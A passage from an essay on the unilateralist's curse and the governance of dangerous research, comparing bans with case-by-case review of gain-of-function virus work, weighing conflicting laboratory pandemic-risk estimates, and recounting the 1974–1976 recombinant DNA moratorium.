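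There is also a case for excluding from the vote some people who could do the work. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, each able to carry out a geoengineering project that would affect the whole world. Four agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth also wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting it vote seems unfair, since it would influence the others' decision without giving up any of its freedom. Excluding it would also give nations a reason to accept the result.

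Excluding the fifth nation does not stop it from running the experiment, though. In the model, if one of five voters privately intends to act whenever her own estimate is above zero, the harmful experiment goes ahead 17% of the time (computed), slightly more often than if the group had appointed a single decider. Most of the vote's advantage therefore depends on everyone abiding by the result.

### Why deferring to national law is not enough

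A scientist who obeys her country's law may still not be deferring enough if her research has consequences across borders. National laws often prevent individuals from acting alone by giving decisions to a democratic process or an authority. For research like this, however, deferring to national law only moves the unilateralist situation from scientists to countries.

Better national procedures reduce the problem but do not remove it. Suppose twenty countries could each host the harmful experiment, and each decides by a majority vote of a five-member panel. If each panel has a 3.1% chance of wrongly approving the experiment, the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is 47% (computed). If each country relied on one person's judgement instead, the chance would be 97%. These figures would be somewhat lower if countries read one another's assessments, because they would then make more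 similar mistakes. Approval also does not guarantee that anyone will carry out the experiment.

The rule about existing institutions recommends deferring to them only where the unilateralist's curse would disappear if everyone deferred. National law doesn't meet that condition whenever scientists in several countries could do the work and its effects would cross borders. A scientist then has a reason to consider what her colleagues abroad and their governments have decided, as well as what her own government permits.

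Armstrong is more optimistic about the international level. He finds it very unlikely that a single city would start a geoengineering project over the objections of the rest of the world, because governments are experienced in negotiating such things. Negotiation forces them to share information and estimates, which tends to counter the curse even when that isn't its purpose. He compares this to agreements on pollution, but that problem was visible and talks could take years, whereas a laboratory can finish an experiment long before diplomats learn that it is possible.

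### Progress made by dissenters

The most awkward evidence against the principle is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that following it in the past would have made things better. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks, who often acted against the wishes of their contemporaries and of powerful institutions. The 2013 version gives the example of Galileo. On a plain reading of the principle, he should have listened to the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth moves round the Sun, an implication Bostrom and colleagues called embarrassing. The published paper keeps the general objection but omits Galileo.

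Both versions reply that people may remember when acting alone turned out well and forget the failures, especially if the successes were rarer but more spectacular. They also argue that scholars in past centuries were far too deferential, so the curse may have done some good by countering that deference.

A further reply, found only in the working paper, is that humanity may simply have been lucky. A long run of lucky results would normally be implausible, but the separate gambles may in effect have been one large bet on science that turned out well. If luck is the explanation, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was instead offsetting too much deference, removing the curse could do harm wherever that deference persists. These replies show that the historical record is compatible with the principle, but they provide no evidence that following it would have improved matters.

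In the LessWrong essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, Hornbein (2020) says the concession should count for more. He adds four people to the example of Galileo: Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a nuclear alarm to be false; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. He argues that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far exceed the costs. Where caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, he thinks people already understand the dangers and well-meaning individuals are at most a minor part of the problem.

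Few of these cases resemble the one in the model. Schindler and Tubman faced opponents who did not share their aims, whereas the principle applies to people who want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. Galileo's case is also doubtful because, according to a note in the working paper, it is unclear whether many others could have done what he did, or whether everyone involved cared only about the common good. Semmelweis fits better, since other doctors presumably also wanted their patients to live. But one hospital could try handwashing and stop if it did not work, while others waited for the results, which is not possible once a virus has escaped.

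Hornbein's claim about dangerous fields is also hard to reconcile with the record of dual-use research. The mousepox and ferret experiments had legitimate aims, and experts were still arguing about the ferret work years later. He is more convincing when he says that anyone who wants to stop a project should explain the specific harm it would do, rather than rely on a general warning about acting alone. The curse is a reason to seek other people's judgement, but it cannot show that a particular experiment is dangerous.

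Readers of the essay disagreed about whether the past is still a guide. One argued that acting alone can suddenly stop being good, because technology has entered a different phase. Another replied that people in every age could have made the same claim. For hazardous research, it is more useful to ask whether a particular mistake could be reversed, which doesn't require a view about the age as a whole.

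### Whistleblowers

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the colleagues who had access to the papers presumably thought he should not leak them. If he had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet, which seems the wrong result. The working paper discusses this case under the power of established groups, while the published version treats it as part of the objection from history.

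The reply is that Ellsberg should have imagined a larger electorate. Many members of the public might have voted for the leak, and they had as much at stake as the officials. This defends Ellsberg's decision, but if each person may choose whose votes to imagine, almost anyone who wants to act alone can think of an electorate that would approve. The reply works only if people choose the electorate by some criterion other than the result they want, such as who would bear the harm.

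A reader of Hornbein's essay answered more convincingly that many of those who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Their silence was therefore poor evidence that publication would harm the public. The same reasoning would justify a scientist in reporting that her laboratory is hiding accidents, since her colleagues have an interest in silence, but not in publishing the laboratory's methods. She can usually alert a regulator to a danger without telling everyone how to reproduce it.

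### Power for groups that already have it

The working paper raises another objection, which the published version does not make separately. If people become better at acting together, groups that are already powerful may benefit most. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. The rest of society is better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. The principle is meant for people who care about the common good, so it does not strictly apply to the bosses, but a footnote says they may believe they care about it.

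Their main answer is again to define the group more broadly, so that it includes those the cartel harms. That is right in theory, but in practice someone needs the authority to include them. In Armstrong's description of how international agreements come about, talks continue until all the powerful parties at least grudgingly accept the result, by which time the weaker objectors are few and the others overrule them. Such an agreement would stop a single country from acting alone, but it could still expose poorer countries to a risk they had opposed.

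The worry about deference also applies to secrecy. If the staff of *The Progressive* had deferred to the governments that held the secret of the hydrogen bomb, they would have reinforced the control over nuclear policy that they objected to. Scientists who hand over decisions about dangerous research can reasonably ask who will make those decisions and how outsiders can challenge them, even if the details of the research stay secret.

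### Existing pressure to conform

The principle would also do harm if people already deferred enough. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* suggests that people may already do roughly what Bostrom recommends unconsciously, so a deliberate effort to conform would make them defer too much. Hornbein lists pressures to conform that he expects to last as long as human beings do: loyalty to friends, the habit of going along with a group, and punishments that range from prison to the loss of funding and promotion.

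Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle would make matters worse in a group already too reluctant to act. They think science since the Enlightenment is different because it honours originality and being first. That is plausible, and Armstrong agrees that competition obliges researchers to defend their own projects. But neither Armstrong nor Bostrom and colleagues measure how the rewards for originality compare with the pressures Hornbein lists.

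Pressure to conform can also lead a group's members to share the same errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. One of Hornbein's readers points out that if most of a group takes its opinion from one respected figure, a majority may represent a single judgement. The reader advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to Bostrom's slogan. Committee members could write down their assessments before the discussion begins, so that they form their own judgements even if they later defer to the group's decision.

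The experiments by Lewis and colleagues are the nearest thing to direct evidence on whether people already hold back enough. Participants usually still acted too often, which is evidence against the idea that instinct is enough. But fear of blame did restrain small groups who knew that the stakes were high, so the right amount of extra caution varies. A few specialised laboratories that already fear being blamed for an accident may need only part of the correction, and applying all of it would make them forgo some good experiments. Twenty groups with cheap equipment and little idea of the danger probably need all of it.

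## Choosing between a ban and case-by-case review

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to let a group decide whether dangerous research goes ahead, but it doesn't settle what the group should decide. A committee of scientists, a funding agency or a conference of states could permit every experiment in a field, review each one, or forbid them all. The best choice depends on how much harm the worst experiments could do, how much good the others would do, and how well reviewers can tell them apart.

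Most of the debate has been about experiments that make influenza and similar viruses more dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported that year's US funding pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They call the products of such experiments "potential pandemic pathogens", meaning new microbes that would probably cause serious disease in people and spread efficiently among them.

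### The case for a broad ban

One argument for a ban is that some harms from research are irreversible, while a postponed experiment can still be run later. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that nobody has ever stopped a readily transmissible influenza virus from spreading globally once it was widespread. Published methods can't be withdrawn either, so any estimate of the risk of misuse has to include people who may acquire the skills decades from now. But people may also die because of a delay, if a natural pandemic arrives before the research that would have made it milder. Irreversibility is therefore a good argument for a ban only where the research is unlikely to prevent harm on a similar scale.

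Reviewers may also lack the information they need to judge a project's risks. *Biosecurity Policy in the US* (Lev and Samimian-Darash, 2014) examined a policy that asked scientists to weigh the risks and benefits of dual-use projects. Scientists can judge the benefits, how bad misuse would be, and perhaps how difficult it would be. They cannot know whether any group intends to misuse the work, what that group can do, or whether the security services would stop it. Intelligence agencies hold that information and are unlikely to share it with hundreds of reviewers. Reviewers therefore have to guess, and will sometimes approve work that someone is likely to misuse or obstruct work that nobody would misuse.

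Publishing the botulism paper without the toxin's sequence seems to have been a mistake of the latter kind. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, report that existing antiserum neutralised the toxin after all, and that withholding the sequence delayed other laboratories in finding this out.

A ban avoids only part of this difficulty, because somebody still has to judge which class of research is dangerous enough to forbid. But they make that judgement once, with time to take secret advice, instead of for every project. Lev and Samimian-Darash do not propose a ban. They want scientists and security agencies to find a way to work together, and policymakers to admit the limits of review if that proves impossible.

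A ban is also simpler to apply than case-by-case review. An official enforcing a ban has to decide whether an experiment belongs to the forbidden class, whereas a reviewer also has to decide whether it is worth the risk. But the boundary of the class can be unclear. After the 2014 pause began, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, identified 18 projects that might fall within it, and then had to negotiate with the investigators over which ones did.

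Reviewers are also under pressure to approve research. Some scientists opposed the moratorium because it could damage the funding and careers of the researchers involved, and a reviewer who works alongside the applicant will presumably feel that concern more strongly. Lipsitch and Inglesby therefore want people with no personal stake to direct the assessment, using figures instead of assurances that a particular laboratory is safe. A ban leaves less room for persuasion, although applicants can still lobby whoever grants exemptions.

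Few critics want to ban gain-of-function research in the broad sense. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, appeal to the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics, which permits experiments that endanger life only if the humanitarian benefits sufficiently offset the risk and no safer method would achieve them. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that experiments to make bird flu more transmissible clearly failed to justify their risks, but they expected that some of the other paused work might resume. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good*, Lipsitch wrote a few weeks later that research on potential pandemic pathogens should stop altogether.

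These proposals would forbid a whole class of research, but the class is small. The pause covered 18 projects, compared with more than 250 active NIH projects on influenza and coronaviruses.

### The case for targeted controls

People can favour targeted controls and still think the research is dangerous. Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, consider it highly likely that a precursor of the virus behind COVID-19 escaped accidentally from a laboratory in Wuhan, though this remains disputed. They nevertheless oppose an outright ban because they think the research helps scientists forecast outbreaks and develop vaccines and drugs. They propose assessing each project before laboratory work begins and checking that no safer method, such as a computer model or a milder microbe, could answer the same question.

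Imperiale and Casadevall would judge a project mainly by the importance of its question. If public health officials need to know whether a wild virus could spread among mammals, they think an experiment to find out can be justified under safe conditions. Giving HIV new ways to spread could not be justified, because it would answer no medically important question. This test is a sensible way to reject pointless risks, but it helps less with the hardest cases, because an important question may require the most dangerous experiment, as the ferret studies showed.

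Selgelid proposes eight considerations, including whether the risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit and whether other countries accept the work. A project can do better or worse on each, so he places projects on a spectrum from clearly acceptable to clearly unacceptable, without a sharp line between them. That describes the ethics well, but a funder has to approve or refuse each grant, so it has to set a cutoff.

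Vague boundaries are an argument against a ban because it would stop everything within them, including harmless research. Broadly defined, gain-of-function research includes engineering microbes to produce insulin and making crops resistant to pests. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* traces the dispute back to the bird flu studies and argues that better biosafety rules need a more precise definition of the worrying experiments. Lists of dangerous organisms are more precise, but they omit threats that experts haven't anticipated. Imperiale and Casadevall give the example of Zika, which emerged as a pandemic threat with little or no warning from experts. Many targeted controls rely on the same lists, so they have this problem too.

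Giordano and DiEuliis also argue that a national ban cannot stop work abroad and may let rival states get ahead. Lipsitch and Inglesby likewise expected the work to spread to less experienced laboratories, attracted by the prestige it had brought others, but they concluded that countries needed common rules. The risk of relocation is a strong argument against relying on a national ban alone, but a weaker one for review, because strict review can also drive work abroad. Giordano and DiEuliis propose a global oversight body, perhaps under the WHO, but states would have to agree to that as they would to a global ban.

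Finally, a ban may make scientists less willing to cooperate with regulators. Regulators often depend on scientists to report unexpected results, and scientists who expect to lose their project may be slower to do so. Imperiale and Casadevall cite surveys suggesting that the long dispute was already leading trainees to avoid this kind of virology. The surveys concern the effect of controversy in general, so they do not show that a clear ban would drive away more people than years of uncertain review.

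### An illustrative comparison

A simple model shows the tradeoff between a ban and case-by-case review. Suppose a group must choose one of these rules for a class of proposed projects. A share q of the projects are dangerous, and each one that goes ahead does an expected harm H, the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. The rest are benign, and each yields a benefit B if it goes ahead. Under review, a share f of the benign projects are wrongly stopped and a share m of the dangerous ones are missed. Under a ban, everyone with a benign project obeys, but a share k of the dangerous projects still go ahead in secret or abroad.

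For each project proposed, the average value of review is

(1 − q)(1 − f)B − qmH

and the average value of a ban is −qkH. Review is therefore better when

(1 − q)(1 − f)B > q(m − k)H

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. Suppose that five of 100 proposals are dangerous, that reviewers reject 10% of benign proposals and approve 10% of dangerous ones, and that everyone would obey a ban. On average, review would allow 85.5 benign projects and 0.5 dangerous ones, while a ban would stop all 100. Review therefore allows 171 benign projects for every dangerous one, so a ban is better only if the harm from a dangerous project (H) is more than 171 times the benefit of a benign one (B).

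The group could also permit everything without review. With these numbers, that is best if H is less than about 2.1B. Review is best if H is between 2.1B and 171B, and a ban is best if H is higher.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are computed from the model.

| Assumption | A ban is better once H exceeds |
|---|---|
| As above | 171B |
| 5% of dangerous projects defy the ban | 342B |
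| 10% or more of dangerous projects defy the ban | never |
| Reviewers are as accurate as the majority of five in the last section | about 590B |
| Reviewers miss half of the dangerous projects | about 34B |
| Half of the projects in the class are dangerous | 9B |

If as many dangerous projects defy the ban as get past reviewers, the ban prevents no more harm than review would, and it loses all the benefits of the research that review would allow. This is why people who expect evasion tend to prefer review.

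However, the model assumes that researchers who would defy a ban would accept a reviewer's refusal. If 5% of the dangerous projects that reviewers refuse go ahead anyway, the threshold falls from 342B to about 180B, and review is no longer automatically the better choice when evasion is common. Evasion is a reason to prefer review only if researchers are more willing to obey reviewers than a ban. They may be, since under review they can argue their case and change the design.

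The last row of the table is the most relevant to the proposals critics have made. Only a very large H would justify banning a broad field in which one project in twenty is dangerous, but a moderate H is enough for a small class in which half are. The case for a narrow ban therefore depends largely on whether anyone can define that class accurately.

### Applicants who try several review boards

Case-by-case review can bring back the unilateralist's curse if applicants refused by one board can apply to another. Suppose there are five boards with independent errors, and each has a 10% chance of missing the danger in a project. The chance that at least one approves a dangerous project is then 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Almost every benign project also gets approved eventually. Together, these effects lower the threshold above which a ban is better from 171B to about 46B (computed).

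All five boards are careful, and the applicant may sincerely believe that the first four were wrong. As with researchers who can each act alone, the most favourable judgement decides whether the project goes ahead. If the boards tend to make the same mistakes, reapplying raises the chance of approval by less. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, a dangerous project is approved about 29% of the time (computed).

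Requiring all five boards to approve a project would let through only one dangerous project in 100,000, but it would also block 41% of benign ones. It would be better to assign each project to one board, or to make applicants disclose earlier refusals so that the next board can learn the reasons for them.

Those remedies are feasible within one country or one funding agency, but an applicant may be able to go to a country that has no board. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) cites an index of health security in which only 1% of countries had adequate review for research on especially dangerous pathogens. It also lists the ten countries that had published the most papers on COVID-19, six of which scored zero on a measure of whether a country oversees dual-use research and screens orders for synthetic DNA. Official review in those six countries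 was unlikely to catch dangerous work, though the scores aren't evidence that scientists there were doing any.

Authors have a similar choice at the end of a project. An author who expects a journal to object can post the paper on a preprint server before peer review. Musunuri and colleagues point out that nobody can withdraw the information once it is posted.

### The risk of a pandemic from one laboratory

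Whether H is more than 171 times B, or even 9 times, depends largely on the chance that an experiment starts a pandemic. The best-known estimates of that chance differ by a factor of tens of millions.

Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection spreads around the world. They estimated the chance of infection from American reports on dangerous agents from 2004 to 2010, which recorded four infections at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3, the second-highest level of containment) over 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. They took the chance of global spread, 5% to 60%, from simple models. A more detailed simulation in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* had put it at 10% to 20%. That paper also notes that no infection in the American reports had spread to another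 person.

The result is a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each laboratory-year of work on a transmissible, virulent influenza virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They stated the toll as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but their inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion (computed). They multiplied the chance by the toll to get an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The lower end of that range fits a toll of 17 million better than one of 2 million.

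They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. Laboratories that do this work usually exceed the BSL-3 standard, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, whose infections they did not count, so the true BSL-3 rate is probably higher. Laboratories in some other countries may also be less strict than American ones.

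Fouchier replied in 2015, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, with an estimate for his own laboratory in Rotterdam. He started from the same American reports, adjusted for the conditions in his laboratory, and concluded that an infection would spread to someone else far less often than once every 33 billion years. The table, computed from the two papers, shows how much each adjustment reduces the risk compared with Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

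| Fouchier's adjustment | Reduces the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Ten people have access, compared with an average of 34 | 3.4 |
| None of the recorded American infections involved a virus | 4 |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training and work in pairs | 10 |
| Staff are vaccinated against the virus | 3 |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after any possible exposure | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated people give off less virus | 100 |
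| Exposed staff go into quarantine | 100 |
| The virus spreads less easily than a pandemic strain | 2 |
| All of these together | about 40 million |

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Fouchier based his adjustments for vaccination and drugs on published studies of influenza, and his staff had high levels of antibodies. But the tenfold reduction for equipment and training is, as he says, an assumption, because nobody had measured how well each safety measure worked.

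The absence of viral infections in the American reports is weak evidence that the infection rate is low. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, note that when observers record no cases, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of laboratory-years observed. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15% (computed), not far below the 0.2% they started with. They add that workers have caught viruses in or from high-containment laboratories elsewhere, including China, Singapore and Taiwan, and that laboratories often fail to report infections.

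The two sides also disagree about how to measure exposure. Fouchier divided infections by the number of people with permission to enter a laboratory, some of whom may rarely go in. Lipsitch and Inglesby prefer records from a US government institute that counted hours worked. The institute recorded three infections in 634,500 hours, or about a 1% risk per full-time year of work. That is roughly 170 times the rate per person that Fouchier calculated from the American reports before adjustments (computed). Hours are the better measure, but the institute's records covered 1982 to 2003, and practice may have improved since.

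Perhaps the biggest weakness in Fouchier's estimate is that it multiplies the safeguards' failure probabilities as though they were independent. Quarantine and drugs both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, so that the infected person received neither, Fouchier's other figures would imply a risk about fifty times higher (computed). That risk would still be tiny, so this correction alone falls far short of explaining the gap.

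More generally, no one can be confident enough in such a calculation to rely on the answer. Suppose there is only one chance in a thousand that the safeguards don't work as described and that the real risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure of 0.01%. The overall risk is then at least one in ten million per laboratory-year, over 3,000 times Fouchier's estimate (computed). A figure like his is useful for comparing safety measures, but it cannot establish that the danger is negligible.

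The estimates also describe different laboratories. Fouchier's is for one exceptionally well-equipped laboratory and Lipsitch and Inglesby's is for an average one, so both could be roughly right. In a group of laboratories, most of the risk comes from the least safe one. If thirteen laboratories matched Fouchier's claims and a fourteenth was average, almost all the risk would come from the fourteenth. Deciding whether to license Fouchier therefore requires an estimate for his laboratory, but deciding whether to permit the whole line of research requires knowing who else will take it up.

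Fouchier wanted the work to resume only in laboratories with safeguards comparable to his own. In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz (2015) contrasted Fouchier's one-in-a-million chance of an infection per laboratory-year with the 0.2% from American data. He argued that the expected deaths would be too high even if every laboratory were as safe as Fouchier claimed, and called for an indefinite pause until the work was confined to a few special laboratories with extraordinary precautions. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, Fouchier (2015) rejected such arguments as grounds for restricting a line of research. Yet both men would limit the work to a small number of exceptional laboratories. In practice, they disagree about how exceptional these must be and whether research should stop in the meantime.

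### The Gryphon assessment and later estimates

During the funding pause, the NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits independently. Fouchier had hoped such an assessment would replace his assumptions with exact numbers. Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked at the firm, later wrote in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017) that the field needed more basic research on biosafety to reduce the risk of accidents. If so, the assessment lacked the same measurements Fouchier had lacked.

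Other writers have drawn very different figures from Gryphon's 2016 report. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, it implies a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in American research of this kind causes a global pandemic. The paper doubles this to allow for deliberate misuse, which Gryphon considered about as serious as accidents. It then multiplies by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of the world's research, to get 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide. Multiplying by four also assumes that foreign laboratories are exactly as safe as American ones, which simplifies the calculation but is probably wrong.

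Klotz's organisation, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, arrived at a much lower figure. Its *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017) used mainly Gryphon's numbers to estimate the chance that a worker infected with a modified bird flu virus would start a pandemic. For ten laboratories working for ten years, the chance was 1.8 in 100,000, or about one in 5.6 million per laboratory-year. The estimate covers only one type of virus and one route of escape, so it should be lower than one for the whole field. But even the low end of the other reading is about eleven times higher for a year's work, and the high end is more than 500 times higher (computed).

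| Estimate | What it covers | Chance of a pandemic per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | one average laboratory | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Fouchier | his own laboratory | less than 1 in 33 billion |
| Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation | one laboratory, infected workers only | about 1 in 5.6 million |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | accidents in all American research of this kind | 0.002% to 0.1% |
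| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | accidents and misuse worldwide | 0.016% to 0.8% |

Fouchier's figure is for any onward infection, so the chance of a pandemic would be lower still.

*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, a newer paper, is useful mainly for its count of laboratories working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air among mammals, which it puts at 14 as of 2017. If each laboratory carried the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, the chance of a pandemic would be about 0.14% to 1.4% a year, or 1.4% to 13% over a decade (computed). The paper also counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to especially dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including laboratory-associated outbreaks of SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. These outbreaks show that dangerous viruses do escape from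 modern laboratories, but not how often a modified influenza virus would.

The severity of a pandemic is also uncertain. Fouchier considers the assumed death rates unrealistic because the virus had adapted to ferrets, and adapting a virus to one host often weakens it in others. Ferrets that caught it through the air did not die. He also points out that the 60% figure comes from confirmed human cases of bird flu, which exclude undiagnosed mild infections. These are good reasons to doubt the upper end of the range, but Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower end assumes a death rate of only 1%, and a pandemic at that rate would still kill millions.

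### What the research is worth

The benefits are even harder to quantify. Supporters of the ferret experiments say the work proved that bird flu could become transmissible among mammals, and that knowing this helps the world prepare. They also say the mutations discovered could help surveillance teams recognise dangerous strains in birds and decide which vaccines to make in advance.

Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that the experiments produced knowledge but doubt that it had much practical effect. They saw no sign that the results had changed anyone's plans, and some countries were already stockpiling vaccines against bird flu before the studies. The mutations were also unreliable warnings, because their effects depend on the rest of the virus's genes. One mutation that researchers regarded as a sign of danger appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus without making it more harmful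 or transmissible. Nobody has ever identified a pandemic strain before the pandemic began, so knowledge of the mutations has not contributed to a successful prediction.

These criticisms concern what the work had achieved within a few years. Research can take much longer to prove useful, and Imperiale and Casadevall note that nobody can measure its value at the time. But as Lipsitch and Inglesby reply, other research can have unexpected benefits too. They think the work should be compared with what the same money and effort would achieve elsewhere, such as in vaccine development. If safer work would achieve nearly as much, B is only the small difference between the two.

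Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale (2014) object in *Reply to "Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments"* that funding is not a fixed sum, because public concern about pandemics might bring in extra money for several kinds of research. It might, but that money could still go to the safer projects. Their objection applies only to money that would be available solely for the risky experiments.

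Doubts about how well ferrets predict transmission in humans affect estimates of both the experiment's risk and its benefit. Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, described the link between transmission in ferrets and in people as unsubstantiated, and compiled 240 estimates to examine it. If ferrets are a poor guide, the modified virus is less likely to cause a human pandemic, as Fouchier argues, but the experiment is also weaker evidence that bird flu could cause one naturally. Supporters can't consistently dismiss ferrets when estimating the risk and rely on them when describing the benefit, although the work might still teach scientists how viruses spread through the air.

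Fouchier also argues that the natural risk of an influenza pandemic is orders of magnitude larger than the risk from laboratories. Natural pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, so the chance in any one year is about 3.3%. But his comparison depends on his own estimate of the laboratory risk. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, the risk from 14 laboratories would be about 4% to 40% of the natural risk (computed).

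The comparison indicates roughly how much good the research would have to do. If natural and laboratory pandemics were equally deadly, a laboratory-year with a 0.01% to 0.1% risk of starting a pandemic would have to reduce one year's expected deaths from natural pandemics by 0.3% to 3% to offset the deaths it could be expected to cause (computed). A smaller annual reduction would be enough if it lasted for decades. Research could easily meet that standard if it led to a much better vaccine, but not if it only produced a list of mutations that nobody acted on.

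### Putting the estimates into the comparison

Suppose each dangerous project is one laboratory-year of work on a virus like the ferret strains, and B is the number of lives each benign project saves. Under the illustration's original assumptions, the ban is better if B is less than H/171. For the other two probability estimates, the table uses the range of pandemic deaths that Lipsitch and Inglesby's inputs actually give, 17 million to 1.6 billion. All the thresholds in the table are computed.

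| Source of the probability | Expected deaths per dangerous project | A ban is better if each benign project saves fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 2,000 to 1.4 million | 12 to 8,200 lives |
| Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation | 3 to 290 | 0.02 to 1.7 lives |
| Fouchier | at most 0.05 | at most 0.0003 lives |

On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, a ban looks right for most fields, since few research projects can be expected to save even 12 lives. On Fouchier's figures, a ban would be wrong even if only one benign project in 3,600 saved a life. The figure in the middle row is low enough that reasonable people could disagree about whether a ban is right.

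The threshold depends much less on the quality of review than on the estimate of risk. If reviewers missed half of the dangerous projects instead of a tenth, the threshold would change by a factor of five. Moving from Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate to Fouchier's highest changes it by a factor of about 40,000. Better records of infections and better tests of safety equipment would therefore do more to settle the choice than improving the review committee.

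Benign projects would have to save many more lives to make review the better choice if the ban covered only a small class in which half the projects are dangerous. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, each benign project would have to save more than about 220 lives. On the Center's figures, it would have to save between about a third of a life and 32 lives. A ban only on experiments that make bird flu more transmissible is therefore easier to defend than a ban on gain-of-function research in general, even for someone who thinks Lipsitch and Inglesby greatly overestimated the risk.

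## Running a moratorium: recombinant DNA, bird flu and the 2014 funding pause

When a group cannot yet tell whether certain experiments are worth the risk, it can pause them while it tries to find out. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA work in 1974, and influenza researchers paused some bird flu experiments in 2012. In 2014 the US government stopped funding a somewhat wider range of virus experiments. Each halt covered a short list of experiments and let the rest of the field continue, much like the narrow ban that is easiest to defend, but deciding when to resume the work proved harder than stopping it.

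### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different sources, often different species. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the usual method. Researchers insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides. The usual host was *E. coli*, which worried biologists because some strains live in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease.

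Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a tumour virus when a colleague warned him that it might get into *E. coli* and endanger laboratory workers. Berg put off further experiments because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Two years later, other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of experiment, and Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked".

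By then the National Academy of Sciences had asked Berg to lead a committee on the problem. That July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which they asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid. The eleven signatories were also uneasy about joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but asked only that researchers think carefully before doing it.

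The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards more fully or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories asked the director of the NIH to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, develop ways to limit them and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that nobody had demonstrated any danger and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

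No one could enforce the request, and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Since nobody was inspecting laboratories, this probably means nobody reported a breach. Conditions favoured compliance, though. The technique was about two years old, researchers were still writing to colleagues for the materials, and two of the scientists who had developed it, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had signed the letter.

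In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most recombinant DNA work should proceed under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the main principle of matching containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. It described four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required airlocks, showers and treatment of the exhaust air. It also recommended biological containment, the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

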